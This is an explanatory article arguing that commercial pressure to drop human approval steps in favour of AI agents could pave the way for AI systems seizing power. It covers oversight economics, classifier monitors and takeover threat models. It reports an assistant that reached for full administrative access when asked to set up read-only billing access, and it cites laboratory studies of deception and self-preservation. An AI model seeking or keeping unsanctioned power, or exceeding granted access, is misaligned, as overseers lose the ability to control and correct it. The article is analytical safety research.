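# Competitive pressure toward AI agents as a path from delegated to seized power

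## What does the argument claim?

Competitive pressure toward AI agents is one proposed explanation of how people could lose control of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In the first stage, companies, governments and armies hand decisions to AI systems that act on their own, because systems that wait for a person to approve each step are slower and cost more to run. In the second, some of those systems use the power they were given to take more, against people's will. Researchers often discuss these stages as separate dangers, but this argument claims that the first helps make the second possible.

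### A coding assistant that stops asking

Claude Code is an assistant from the AI company Anthropic that writes and changes software. Programmers can run it in several modes. In plan mode, according to Anthropic's documentation, the assistant reads files and proposes changes but does not edit the source code. In manual mode, it asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, it acts without asking, but a second AI model, called a classifier, reviews its actions and blocks the ones that look dangerous.

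Claude Code used to require manual approval by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which introduced the new mode, called the old setting safe but objected that "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". In August 2026 the company made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gave two reasons. The first was output, since business customers' staff who use auto mode submit about 25% more finished code changes. The second was that human approval had become a weak check. Users approved 97% of requests. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, researchers swapped one request for a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. These are a vendor's tests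 of its own product, and the testers were not working on code they cared about. Still, Anthropic argued that manual approval is unreliable as well as slow, which is a stronger case than speed alone.

This example illustrates most of the argument's terms. A *tool AI* gives information or proposals and leaves every action to a person. Plan mode comes close, though the assistant still runs some commands to explore the code. An *AI agent* chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal without approval at each step, as the assistant does in auto mode. Manual mode keeps a *human in the loop*, meaning that actions wait for a person's approval. This is one form of *human oversight*, which also includes checking work afterwards, correcting it, and stopping the system. A firm that switches its programmers to auto mode is practising *delegation*, which means knowingly giving an AI system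 decisions, access or resources.

*Seizure* means that an AI system gains or keeps power that the people responsible for it did not grant or are trying to withdraw. An incident inside Anthropic shows roughly where seizure begins. Someone asked the assistant to set up read-only access to billing, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. A classifier blocked the step. Anthropic describes a mismatch between the request and the role, which sounds like an ordinary, if alarming, mistake. It would have been attempted seizure if the assistant had been collecting such access to use later for its own purposes.

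A system with such a purpose is *misaligned*, meaning it pursues aims that its designers or users did not intend. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes misalignment from loss of control. A perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but good enough safety measures might also keep a misaligned one under control.

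Tool and agent are the ends of a scale, and most products fall between them. Engineers have long used such scales, which *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea machines. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose five levels, named after what is left for the user to do. If the job is a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy, an *operator* plans the work and asks the system for a search query or a summary. A *collaborator* splits the tasks with the system and can take over at any point. A *consultant* lets the system lead and answers its questions. An *approver* hears from it only in specified risky situations, and an *observer* can only watch. Claude Code's auto mode probably belongs near the approver level,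 since it goes back to asking the user after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Developers can require even a very capable system to consult its user before every action, so nothing in the technology itself forces them to give systems more autonomy. If they do so anyway, the pressure must come from elsewhere, and the usual explanation is competition from rivals.

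### Karnofsky's proposal

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, brought the distinction between tools and agents into the debate on AI risk with a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute. The institute was a nonprofit that wanted to make sure any future superhuman AI would be "Friendly", meaning its goals would be compatible with human welfare. Karnofsky thought the institute had assumed, without asking why, that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system more capable than people in every area, would be an agent with goals.

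Karnofsky's model was Google Maps, which considers possible routes, scores each by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings to get another. Karnofsky generalised this into two short programs, both of which first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the existing data. An agent then executes that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely intermediate outcomes and the other actions that scored well. He argued that programmers can leave out the execution wherever they can separate it from the calculation, and that nearly all existing software already allows this.

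The idea appealed because neither step of the tool's program is an instruction to change anything in the world, so there is no reason to expect it to trick the user. It might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but a person would see the plan before anything happened. If it calculated that more data would help, it would report that instead of collecting the data. Karnofsky also distrusted any scheme that risked the world on an untested theory, and a tool would let people experiment as they went. He expected that a general-purpose tool could also help researchers work out how to build a safe agent, if they ever wanted one.

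Karnofsky had tried the idea out a year earlier on Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and supporter of the institute. In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), he remarked that Google Maps "doesn't drive your car" unless someone connects the car to it, which he thought neither easy nor tempting. Tallinn worried about exactly that kind of connection. Given a sufficiently powerful predictor, he wrote, it is "just a matter of connecting a trivial 'master' program to it", which would repeatedly ask for the best next action and carry out the answer. In his example, the program asks which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that such a predictor would be enormously dangerous, though he worried more about a person using it to gain control of the world.

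A tool's safety therefore depends on people continuing to leave out the last step. Karnofsky knew the objection that teams racing each other for power would build agents to get ahead. He answered in 2012 that anyone who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom out of "shortsighted greed", and that the remedy was security against reckless programmers. Others saw the pressure as broader. One reader commenting on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of the passage, listed trading algorithms, autopilots and guided missiles as cases where people had already chosen agents for their speed, and predicted that tools would not stay tools for long. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* later became the best-known reply of this kind, arguing that agents outperform tools both economically and in intelligence.

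### The five links

Spelled out in full, the argument is a chain of five claims, and quite different kinds of evidence bear on each.

1. **Human oversight costs time and money.** A person has to read a proposal, understand it and respond, and the system waits meanwhile. Researchers can measure this fairly directly, from waiting times, reviewers' wages and the amount of work that gets finished with and without approvals.

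2. **AI agents therefore outperform supervised tools.** The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reasons that agents could do long sequences of work more cheaply than systems that need more oversight, and that this would speed up their adoption in competitive markets. The evidence to look for is a comparison of the same system with and without a human in the loop, counting its errors as well as its speed. A vendor's figure for how much its keenest users produce is weaker, because people who switch modes may differ from those who do not.

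3. **Rivalry makes cautious actors follow.** *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that people who refuse to rely on AI for decisions "will find themselves outpaced by competitors who do". Behind this is *competitive selection*, the process by which firms, states or AI systems that perform better under rivalry spread while others shrink, copy them or disappear. Here the evidence comes from economic and game-theoretic models, from the history of earlier technologies, and from records of how much freedom organisations actually give their agents. Industries that kept a costly safeguard despite competition count against the claim.

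4. **The systems that win are goal-directed, and some are misaligned.** A *goal-directed system* uses a model of the world to choose actions for the outcomes they bring about. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, gives two routes to such systems: developers may build them on purpose, since it is useful to be able to point an AI system at a goal, or the structure may emerge in training. The connection to competition is that customers pay for it. As *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the point, AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because it makes business sense. The further step, from having a goal to *power-seeking*, rests on the observation that money, access and influence help with almost any goal, so that systems with very different aims might all try to get them.

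Evidence on this link comes mostly from laboratory experiments that test models for deception, self-preservation and similar behaviour. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 such studies, covering models available up to mid-2025, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting evidence exists but has serious limitations. The phrase is not a probability estimate. The main limitation was that no study could show convincingly that behaviour in its artificial setting would carry over to ordinary use. Showing this may never be possible for the most dangerous behaviours, because a fully realistic test would itself be unsafe.

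5. **The power people have delegated makes seizure feasible.** Bales lays out the reasoning without endorsing all of it (his own guess is that AI systems will not seek power insatiably). By the time AI systems exceed people in many fields they would also be numerous, and already at work inside military and economic systems. If they then tried to take more power, and could coordinate, they might succeed. Nobody can observe this in advance. The available evidence is indirect: what access agents hold today, what they do in simulations that give them a chance to exceed their permissions, and how readily people could withdraw the access again.

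Links 1 to 3 are about how people and institutions behave, and they would lead to widespread delegation even if every AI system did exactly what its users intended. Links 4 and 5 are about the AI systems themselves, which could be misaligned and power-seeking even without commercial rivalry. This is one reason people have tended to study the two sets of links separately.

### Two drivers, usually set against each other

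One driver is the advantage that institutions relying on AI have over those that do not. This advantage can shift control away from people even if no AI system has aims of its own. Each manager or general who hands over a decision has a defensible reason in their own situation, and people give up control through what *Superintelligence Strategy* calls "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions". They also lose the skills they would need to take the work back. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. Many writers call a far-reaching version of this process gradual disempowerment, a loss of human influence that requires no coordinated takeover.

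The other driver is AI systems taking power for their own goals, which may involve deceiving people or resisting correction. Uuk and colleagues use the *International AI Safety Report*'s terms for the two drivers. Passive loss of control happens when delegated decisions become too complex or opaque for people to oversee, and active loss of control happens when AI systems work around or against oversight.

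Much of the literature separates loss of control through delegation from loss of control that AI systems actively bring about. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lists "loss of control via inferiority", in which people let AI systems decide because they decide better, separately from "competent non-aligned agents". It notes against the first argument that owning software far better than oneself at some task does not generally disempower anyone, and against the second that AI systems may not tend to have goals that are bad for people. Uuk and colleagues assess only the active kind and leave delegation out of scope. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* instead covers both with a single definition, in which AI systems come to operate outside human control, with no clear path to regaining it.

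The argument treats the drivers as sequential, in that reliance on AI systems comes first and supplies what they would need to seize power. A system that already trades, manages staff and deploys software starts with money and access to networks, which a system that only answers questions would have to obtain. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches AI safety, describes competitive incentives to delegate as giving AI systems "a relatively powerful starting point". On this view, competition both opens positions of power to AI systems and determines which kind of system fills them.

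AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* includes the shift from delegated to seized power as one of its steps. It claims that once people have chosen to hand most decisions to AI systems, the systems will often be able to make decisions that nobody gave them, because they are skilled enough at decision-making to manipulate the situation. The page also quotes an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no adult he can trust. He must hire someone to run it, and that person will control the company from the first day. Many people apply, but he cannot tell from interviews and trial periods which candidates have his interests at heart and which are merely good at interviews.

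The weaker version of the sequential claim is that delegating power to AI agents makes a later seizure easier. The stronger version is that a large-scale seizure could hardly happen without delegation. If so, keeping people in charge of money, infrastructure and weapons would guard against both dangers. That would not be enough if the dangers are separate, because a misaligned system might escape from the laboratory testing it before any firm or army had given it anything to run.

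## Why does human oversight slow AI down and cost money?

When engineers speed up one part of a process, the parts they leave alone take up a growing share of the total time. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen's economic case against tool AI, first published in 2016, applies this to the person who approves an AI system's actions. As the software gets faster and the person does not, waiting for approval takes up more of the total time, and a firm gains more by removing the person.

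### The slowest step

Engineers know the bottleneck effect as Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here *p* is the share of the original time that an improvement affects, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. The remaining share, 1 − *p*, stays the same however large *s* gets, so the speedup cannot exceed 1/(1 − *p*).

Branwen's example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a person accounts for half the delay in each decision, even infinitely fast software could only double the firm's speed, which Branwen calls "a crippling disadvantage". He also says that eliminating a step that takes 10% of the time can raise output by at most 10%. The limit is actually about 11%, because the work then takes 90% as long and output rises to 1/0.9 of its previous level. The gap is larger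 for longer steps, since removing one that takes half the time raises output by 100%, not 50%.

Suppose a task takes a person 240 minutes. An agent does it in 20 minutes and a person takes another 20 to review the result, so the task takes 40 minutes and is done 6 times faster. Then a new version of the agent needs only 2 minutes. The agent is now ten times faster, but the task still takes 22 minutes with review, which is 10.9 times faster than the unaided person. Without review, it would be 120 times faster.

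| Agent's working time | Review of every task | Review of one task in ten (average) | No review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 40 minutes (6-fold) | 22 minutes (10.9-fold) | 20 minutes (12-fold) |
| 2 minutes | 22 minutes (10.9-fold) | 4 minutes (60-fold) | 2 minutes (120-fold) |

Dropping the review would have doubled the speed with the first agent. With the second, it multiplies the speed by 11, although the reviewer is as quick and careful as before. As long as a full review takes 20 minutes, no future agent can push the gain past 12-fold. Better summaries or AI assistance might shorten the review, and a five-minute review would raise that ceiling to 48-fold, but a person might miss more problems in that time.

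These figures measure delay, the time one task takes from start to finish. With enough reviewers, delay need not reduce throughput, the number of tasks finished per hour, because the agent can start the next task while the last one waits. The faster agent completes 30 tasks an hour and one reviewer can check three, so ten reviewers would keep up. At an assumed wage of $60 an hour, they would cost $600 an hour, or $20 per task, and each task would still take 22 minutes. A firm that processes insurance claims might pay that. The extra reviewers wouldn't help a trading firm, because the price would have moved by the time any of them answered.

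Checking only a sample reduces both the delay and the expense. If one reviewer looks at a random tenth of the tasks, the wage bill falls to $2 per task and the other nine-tenths proceed without review, along with most of the mistakes. A reviewer who notices half the errors in the work they see would stop only one error in twenty overall. If 2% of tasks contain an error, the agent makes about five errors in an eight-hour day, and the reviewer notices roughly one every four days. The reviewer could eventually estimate the error rate from these, but it could take weeks to notice that the rate had doubled.

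A firm can spend less on oversight by choosing which tasks to check. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler suggests that AI systems could ask for human advice when they expect people to care about a choice and are unsure whether those people would approve. This would save reviewers a lot of time, but it relies on the system to flag its own doubtful cases, which makes it a weak safeguard against a system that might have aims of its own.

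### When a check is worth its price

Review is worth paying for, in purely financial terms, when

chance of a harmful error × share of errors caught × loss per error > cost of review + cost of delay

If an agent makes errors on 2% of tasks, a reviewer catches half of them, and each missed error costs $5,000, review saves an average of $50 per task (0.02 × 0.5 × $5,000). If the reviewer's time costs $20 per task, review is worthwhile as long as the delay costs less than $30. With a better agent that makes errors on only 0.5% of tasks, the same review saves $12.50, which is less than the cost of the reviewer's time. Before counting any cost of delay, the break-even error rate in this example is 0.8%.

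Review becomes harder to justify as an agent improves, because a faster agent makes the delay more noticeable and a more reliable one leaves the reviewer less to catch. But review is worth more when the potential loss is larger. With $50,000 at stake instead of $5,000, it is worth $125 even at the lower error rate. Branwen's essay likewise concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters might slow or stop the adoption of agents, though it adds that "the pressure will always be there". A firm deciding whether to review will also tend to count only its own losses, not those that fall on outsiders.

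The calculation is least reliable where the stakes are highest, because nobody has a good estimate of how often rare disasters happen. A rough statistical rule is that after *n* independent trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. An agent that has completed 1,000 tasks without a failure might still fail three times in a thousand. If a failure would cost $1 million and a reviewer would catch half of them, review could be worth as much as $1,500 per task. A manager who has seen 1,000 approvals without incident will probably think it is worth much less.

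Reviewers also make mistakes, such as rejecting good work or "correcting" a right answer. The expected cost of these mistakes, which must be subtracted from the benefit of review, is the chance that the agent was right, times the chance that the reviewer spoils correct work, times the resulting loss. If the reviewer spoils 1% of correct results, at the same $5,000 each, this costs $49 per task with the less reliable agent, almost as much as the $50 benefit. With the better agent it costs $49.75 against a benefit of $12.50, so the firm would lose money even if the reviewer were unpaid. Spoiled work will often cost less than a missed error, since a wrongly blocked payment can go out the next day, and that would make review more worthwhile.

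Some of what looks like review is part of the job. Drexler argues that engineering design includes finding out what people want, so human oversight is "not an impediment, but a source of value". A client who looks at a draft and says the kitchen is on the wrong side of the house is helping the architect design it. The break-even rule accounts for this benefit only if a design nobody wanted counts as an error.

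### Trading and chess

Branwen's main example of a missing human in the loop is Knight Capital, an American broker whose trading software ran out of control on 1 August 2012. Branwen finds the disaster unsurprising because no high-frequency trading firm could stay profitable with many people in its loops. With so few people, it is hard to find a fault before the losses mount.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, investigated. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that a few days earlier, a technician had copied new code to only seven of the eight servers that sent out the firm's orders. The eighth still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, programmers had moved the counter that the function used to detect when an order was complete, and nobody had retested the function. When the market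 opened, the eighth server kept sending orders for trades that had already gone through. In 45 minutes, Knight made over 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and it lost more than $460 million.

No one could approve nearly 1,500 trades a second one at a time, so the case supports Branwen on that point. But the checks that Knight lacked would not have slowed trading. Nobody required a second technician to review the installation, and the SEC concluded that "a simple double-check" could have prevented the event. A check with only a one in 10,000 chance of preventing a loss that size would have been worth $46,000. Knight also had no automatic stop for when the firm's total exposure passed a limit. Its main risk monitor depended on someone watching the screen who had memorized the limits. Before trading began, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault, but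 it did not label them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

People at Knight intervened during the 45 minutes and made things worse. Thinking the new code was at fault, they removed it from the seven servers where it worked, which set off the old function there too. A human in the loop during trading would have been little use. Knight seems to have needed careful human checks before the market opened and an automatic cut-off once trading began.

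Branwen's other main example is chess played by teams of a person and a program, known as *centaurs*. Branwen writes that grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s the programs did most of the playing, and people, not always grandmasters, picked among their suggestions. From about 2007 teams increasingly lost through human error, including misclicks, and people now mostly help by preparing openings.

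*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) reports that teams of humans and computers outperformed both the best humans and the best machines in a series of "freestyle" chess tournaments between 2005 and 2008. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compared 850 performances from those tournaments with 849 by computers playing alone in the same years, using a later program, Stockfish 4, to judge the moves. Freestyle entrants took 85 of the top 100 places when performances were ranked by how often they matched Stockfish's preferred move, but their average error was slightly larger than the computers'. The teams had a clear advantage on only one measure, so it is hard to date the point at which people became a burden.

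Computers have since taken over the human partner's role as well. According to *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, that role was mostly to decide which program to trust when the programs disagreed. Researchers have now built a system that switches between up to ten chess programs and plays better than the single program they started from. Shoresh obtained a similar result with a simulated team of two programs, one that imitates human players and one that learned by playing against itself. The human-like program contributed to the team, but a trained network was better than a chess expert at deciding when to use it.

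Time pressure cannot explain all of this. In correspondence chess, players have almost unlimited time to think and may use any program they like, so the delay a human adds hardly matters. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* reports that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with twelve more wins than losses. A poster on the forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champio* noticed that in the 32nd final, nobody except the player who came last won or lost more than two games. Human skill seems to make very little difference when everyone has a strong program. No program played without a human in that final, so the results do not prove that a program alone would do as well as a person with one. Still, correspondence chess looks more like a case of people running out of useful corrections than of people being too slow.

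*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, warns against treating centaur chess as either a success or a failure. It describes a moving boundary between tasks where a human and a machine together beat either one alone and tasks where the stronger partner does at least as well alone. That seems right, but chess is a favorable case for machines because the rules are fixed, the result is clear and a lost game harms nobody. Branwen also mentions airline pilots, blaming their errors for most accidents and doubting that they make flying safer overall. Accident records cannot settle that because they leave out the flights that pilots saved.

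### Do people improve an AI system's answers?

Experiments on human-AI teams give a broader check on the "share caught" and "errors introduced" in the break-even rule. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare results across tasks, it used Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. Teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

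The average combines opposite results. Teams beat both the person and the AI working alone when the person was the stronger partner (g = 0.46), but adding a person made the result worse when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). In one of the experiments, people sorting bird photographs scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. On another task in that experiment, spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to overrule the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, the person made the final decision, much as an approver does.

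That meta-analysis mostly covers AI from before chatbots, and even then the losses were not uniform. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the analysis found no overall effect when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. But newer evidence has not overturned the main result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. Teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than whichever partner did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experimenters never tested the AI by itself. Teams did better when people and AI did separate parts of the work, but that comparison was exploratory and cannot show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

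*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, half of them with access to a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference too small to rule out chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it, so the doctors who had access to it missed most of what it could have added.

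Two other studies suggest that the design of the collaboration is part of the problem. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer afterwards. Where people saw the AI's explanations but never the outcomes, teams did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.31). Where they saw both, the estimate was positive (g = 0.3), though the uncertainty still included zero. None of the experimenters had varied feedback deliberately, so this is a correlation, but a causal link is plausible because people can hardly learn when to distrust a system if nobody tells them when it was wrong. Someone who approves an agent's actions all day may get similarly little feedback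 about the agent's mistakes.

Riedl and Weidmann (2026) found in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* that people answered questions better when they could chat with a language model. They analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two models. People alone got 55.5% right. Working with GPT-4o, which scored 71% alone, raised their performance by an estimated 24 percentage points, and the pairs did better than the model by itself. Even Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 39% alone, added 16 points. People improved on questions the AI could not solve alone, so they were not just copying its answers. But chatting with GPT-4o also led people to change a right answer to a wrong one on an estimated 8.6% of tasks.

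The same researchers also studied 1,621 people who received a fixed recommendation with an explanation and could not discuss it. On every question that the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. An approval prompt is much more like this arrangement than like a conversation. A reviewer who sees only the agent's proposal may be least useful when the agent is wrong, which is when review is needed.

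These results don't justify dropping review everywhere. The experiments measure average performance on ordinary questions, but a firm might keep an approver for the one action in 10,000 that would empty its bank account. They also leave out work that neither partner can do alone. The models tested, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, are far behind the best models of late 2026. Since people add most where they are the stronger partner, better AI should leave fewer tasks where a second opinion raises average performance.

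### Oversight from outside the loop

Drexler challenges the assumption that oversight has to cause delay. His 2019 report describes advanced AI as a large collection of specialised services, some of which develop new services, instead of a single agent with goals. Section 24 addresses the concern that competition for speed would push people out of AI research. Drexler distinguishes three roles for them. *Participation* means acting inside the research process, which may have to wait for the person. *Guidance* means setting the research's objectives and assessing its results. *Monitoring* means watching what it does, what resources it uses and what its products can do, so that people can step in. Only participation has to happen inside the research process, and Drexler treats it as optional. Automated research could then run at full speed while people guide and monitor it from outside.

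Under Amdahl's law, if no step waits for a human, then *p* equals 1 and the whole process speeds up by a factor of *s*. This speedup depends on the next round of work not needing a person's assessment of the last one. If an automated research cycle takes an hour and people assess the results once a week, 168 cycles run between assessments. If the work goes in the wrong direction after the third cycle, the other 165 are wasted. A competitive laboratory would then want either more frequent human guidance, which means waiting, or a machine to provide the guidance.

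Monitoring from outside also lets the system act without waiting for approval, so it can do harm before anyone reacts. The expected damage is roughly the number of harmful actions per minute, times the minutes until someone stops the system, times the loss from each action. Drexler can reasonably ignore this damage for basic research, because a flawed algorithm does no harm until somebody uses it, and people can discard it first. He explicitly leaves out applications that act on the world, such as the trading Branwen describes. At Knight Capital, senior staff did see the unexplained positions piling up when the market opened.

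Faster monitors would shorten the exposure, and Drexler proposes using AI systems to watch other AI systems and intervene if necessary. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode does this for individual commands. This keeps the agent fast, but the person then supervises the monitor instead of the agent, and the share of errors caught depends on the monitor.

For decisions in the world, Drexler offers a different defence. He accepts that competition will favour direct AI control where decisions must be made in seconds, as in missile guidance and financial trading. In high-level strategy, he thinks quality matters more than speed, and that any system able to make excellent decisions could offer people excellent options instead. The formula gives his view some support. If a plan takes 30 days to carry out and a person spends one day choosing it, removing the person makes the process only about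 3% faster. But if AI systems later cut the 30 days to three, the person's day would take up a quarter of the total time, and if they cut it to one, half.

Drexler suggests that a decision maker under time pressure could scan a menu of good options and make "a quick, gut choice". This would keep the delay short but make the person less likely to notice a bad option, and the doctors and hotel-review readers did not notice enough even when they had time.

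## Are agents more capable than tools, or only faster?

In the second half of *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that an AI system that can choose actions will also learn and reason better than one that only responds to questions. If so, a firm that insists on a tool gets worse answers as well as slower ones. A firm willing to keep its approvals if they only caused delay would then have a reason to drop them. The pressure to drop them would also reach slow-moving work such as drug research and high-level strategy, where Drexler thought people could stay in charge.

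### Choosing what to learn from

Branwen uses "action" to cover much more than placing trades or running commands. Any system that learns depends on choices about which examples to study, how long to work on each problem and what to find out next. Engineers can fix these choices in advance or train the system to make them through *reinforcement learning*, in which it tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that earn a reward.

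Choosing which data to collect can greatly reduce how much is needed. Suppose a drug becomes toxic above a certain dose, and a laboratory wants to locate that cutoff to within a thousandth of the possible range. If it tests doses at random, it will need about 1,000 tests. If it uses each result to choose the next dose, it can test the middle of the range, discard the half that cannot contain the cutoff, and repeat. Ten tests are enough, because halving the range ten times divides it by 1,024. In general, the number of tests falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε), where ε is the acceptable error. Branwen cites this as a result from *active learning*, the study of systems that pick their own training examples, and calls it a toy problem. With noisy results and no clean cutoff, the savings are usually far smaller.

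Branwen also argues that a system trained only on records of what people did lacks data on situations that people never got into. A Go program trained only on human games can respond badly to a hopeless strategy, because no competent player would have tried it. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves in human games, which brought it to professional level. It became superhuman by playing against itself and reaching positions that the human games did not contain. For a robot learning to grip objects, data from random arm movements would be almost useless, since hardly any of them would end in a grip. The robot has to try its best guess, see what happens and adjust.

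These choices differ in how much freedom they require.

| What the system chooses | Example | What people must give up |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts of an input to concentrate on | Returning to an ambiguous word while translating | Nothing |
| How long to compute | Spending more steps on a hard image | Nothing beyond a computing budget |
| Which stored examples to train on | Studying the cases it gets wrong | Nothing beyond a computing budget |
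| Which new examples to request | Asking for more photographs of cats | Little, since a person can answer each request |
| Which actions to try in the world | Testing recommendations on users | Approval of each action |

A system can make the choices in the first four rows and still be a tool, because it leaves every outside action to a person. Even the drug laboratory could have a scientist approve each dose, and ten approvals are much less work than 1,000 random tests. AlphaGo played its practice games inside a computer, and a program trained that way can display its preferred move, which is all a correspondence chess player needs. Most of Branwen's examples therefore show that agency is useful during training or inside a computation, not that the finished product has to act without approval.

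The last row is harder to reconcile with a tool. Branwen describes how YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video with one that used reinforcement learning to account for a recommendation's later effects. The lead researcher called it the site's largest single launch improvement in two years and said "we can really lead the users toward a different state". No employee could have approved each recommendation. Branwen suspects that Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, works similarly, experimenting on drivers and learning from whether they follow its routes. Nobody decides on the traffic pattern that results from drivers' individual choices about where to turn.

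### An agent can imitate a tool

Branwen also gives a short, general argument, which the essay calls a "trivial proof". An agent can do everything a tool can, since it can restrict itself to giving answers. Where action is no help, it does so and equals the tool. Where action helps, it acts and does better. In symbols, if *T* is the set of behaviours open to a tool and *A* the larger set open to an agent, then

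best result in *A* ≥ best result in *T*

This is true, but it concerns the best behaviour available, and training may not find it. Whatever training does find will fall short by some amount, and the shortfall may be greater for the agent, which has more possibilities to search through. The agent wins in practice only if

gain from being able to act > agent's shortfall − tool's shortfall

Branwen accepts that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn to stop acting where action does not help, and enough time afterward to make up for its losses from exploring. Suppose an agent's mistakes cost a firm $1,000 while it learns when to act, after which it saves $2 per task compared with the tool. It overtakes the tool after 500 tasks. If one of those early mistakes costs $1 million, it needs 500,000 tasks. Mistakes in a simulator do little harm, which is one reason that Go suited this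 method so well and hospital management would not.

Learning when *not* to act is probably the harder condition to meet. A system rewarded for finishing tasks gets little evidence that it should have left something alone, particularly if the damage appears months later or falls on somebody else. The assistant that sought full administrative control to set up read-only billing access had not learned this well enough. A tool might have proposed the same step, but a person would have had to carry it out.

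Branwen concedes that agents of this kind are harder to build and can need much more computation to train, and that some parts may need more data and others less. Branwen still predicts that they will end up better, and that their lead will grow as hardware improves and tasks get harder. Branwen also grants that someone could accept the proof and still believe that agents and tools are equally intelligent, since the inequality allows for a tie.

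A more important limit for this debate is that the proof compares an agent with a tool on its own, whereas Karnofsky's tool comes with a person who can run the experiments it suggests. An agent can imitate a calculator, but whether it can replace the scientist who uses the calculator depends on how capable the agent is.

### Three reasons to expect planners

In *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked whether people would have strong incentives to build the sort of AI system that might seek power. He gave such a system three properties. It outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as science, hacking or military strategy. It does *agentic planning*, which means it makes and executes plans toward objectives, using a model of the world. It also has *strategic awareness*, which means its model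 represents what would follow from gaining or keeping power. Such a system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people turning it off, and would use those predictions in its plans.

A tool that only answers questions can still meet this definition of a goal-directed system if it selects its answers to bring about some outcome. Having a human decide how to use those answers does not by itself control why the system gave them.

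Carlsmith's first reason to expect these systems is that they would be useful. Selling a product, running an experiment and winning a war all involve choosing actions for their likely results, often in new situations with little room for trial and error. Strategic awareness is hard to separate from understanding what is going on. He adds that planning also helps with prediction, because a forecaster has to decide what data to gather and which line of reasoning to pursue, which is much the same argument as Branwen's.

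The second reason is that planners may be the cheapest systems to build with available techniques, even for jobs that don't require planning. Carlsmith compares this to tables. If flammable wood is the cheapest material, demand for tables is in effect an incentive to make flammable tables, even though customers would be just as happy with fireproof ones. Many jobs have little training data of their own, so the efficient way to automate them might be to train one general planner with a broad picture of the world and then adapt it to each job.

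Third, planning may arise as a by-product. If developers train hard enough on a harmless task, such as predicting text, they could end up with a system that makes plans internally. They might not be able to tell that this had happened.

Carlsmith puts most weight on usefulness, and writes that it would be "a substantial source of comfort" if planners were not uniquely useful. This makes sense because the third reason partly depends on the first. Training is more likely to produce planning by accident if planning improves the score. Usefulness is also the reason most directly connected to competition.

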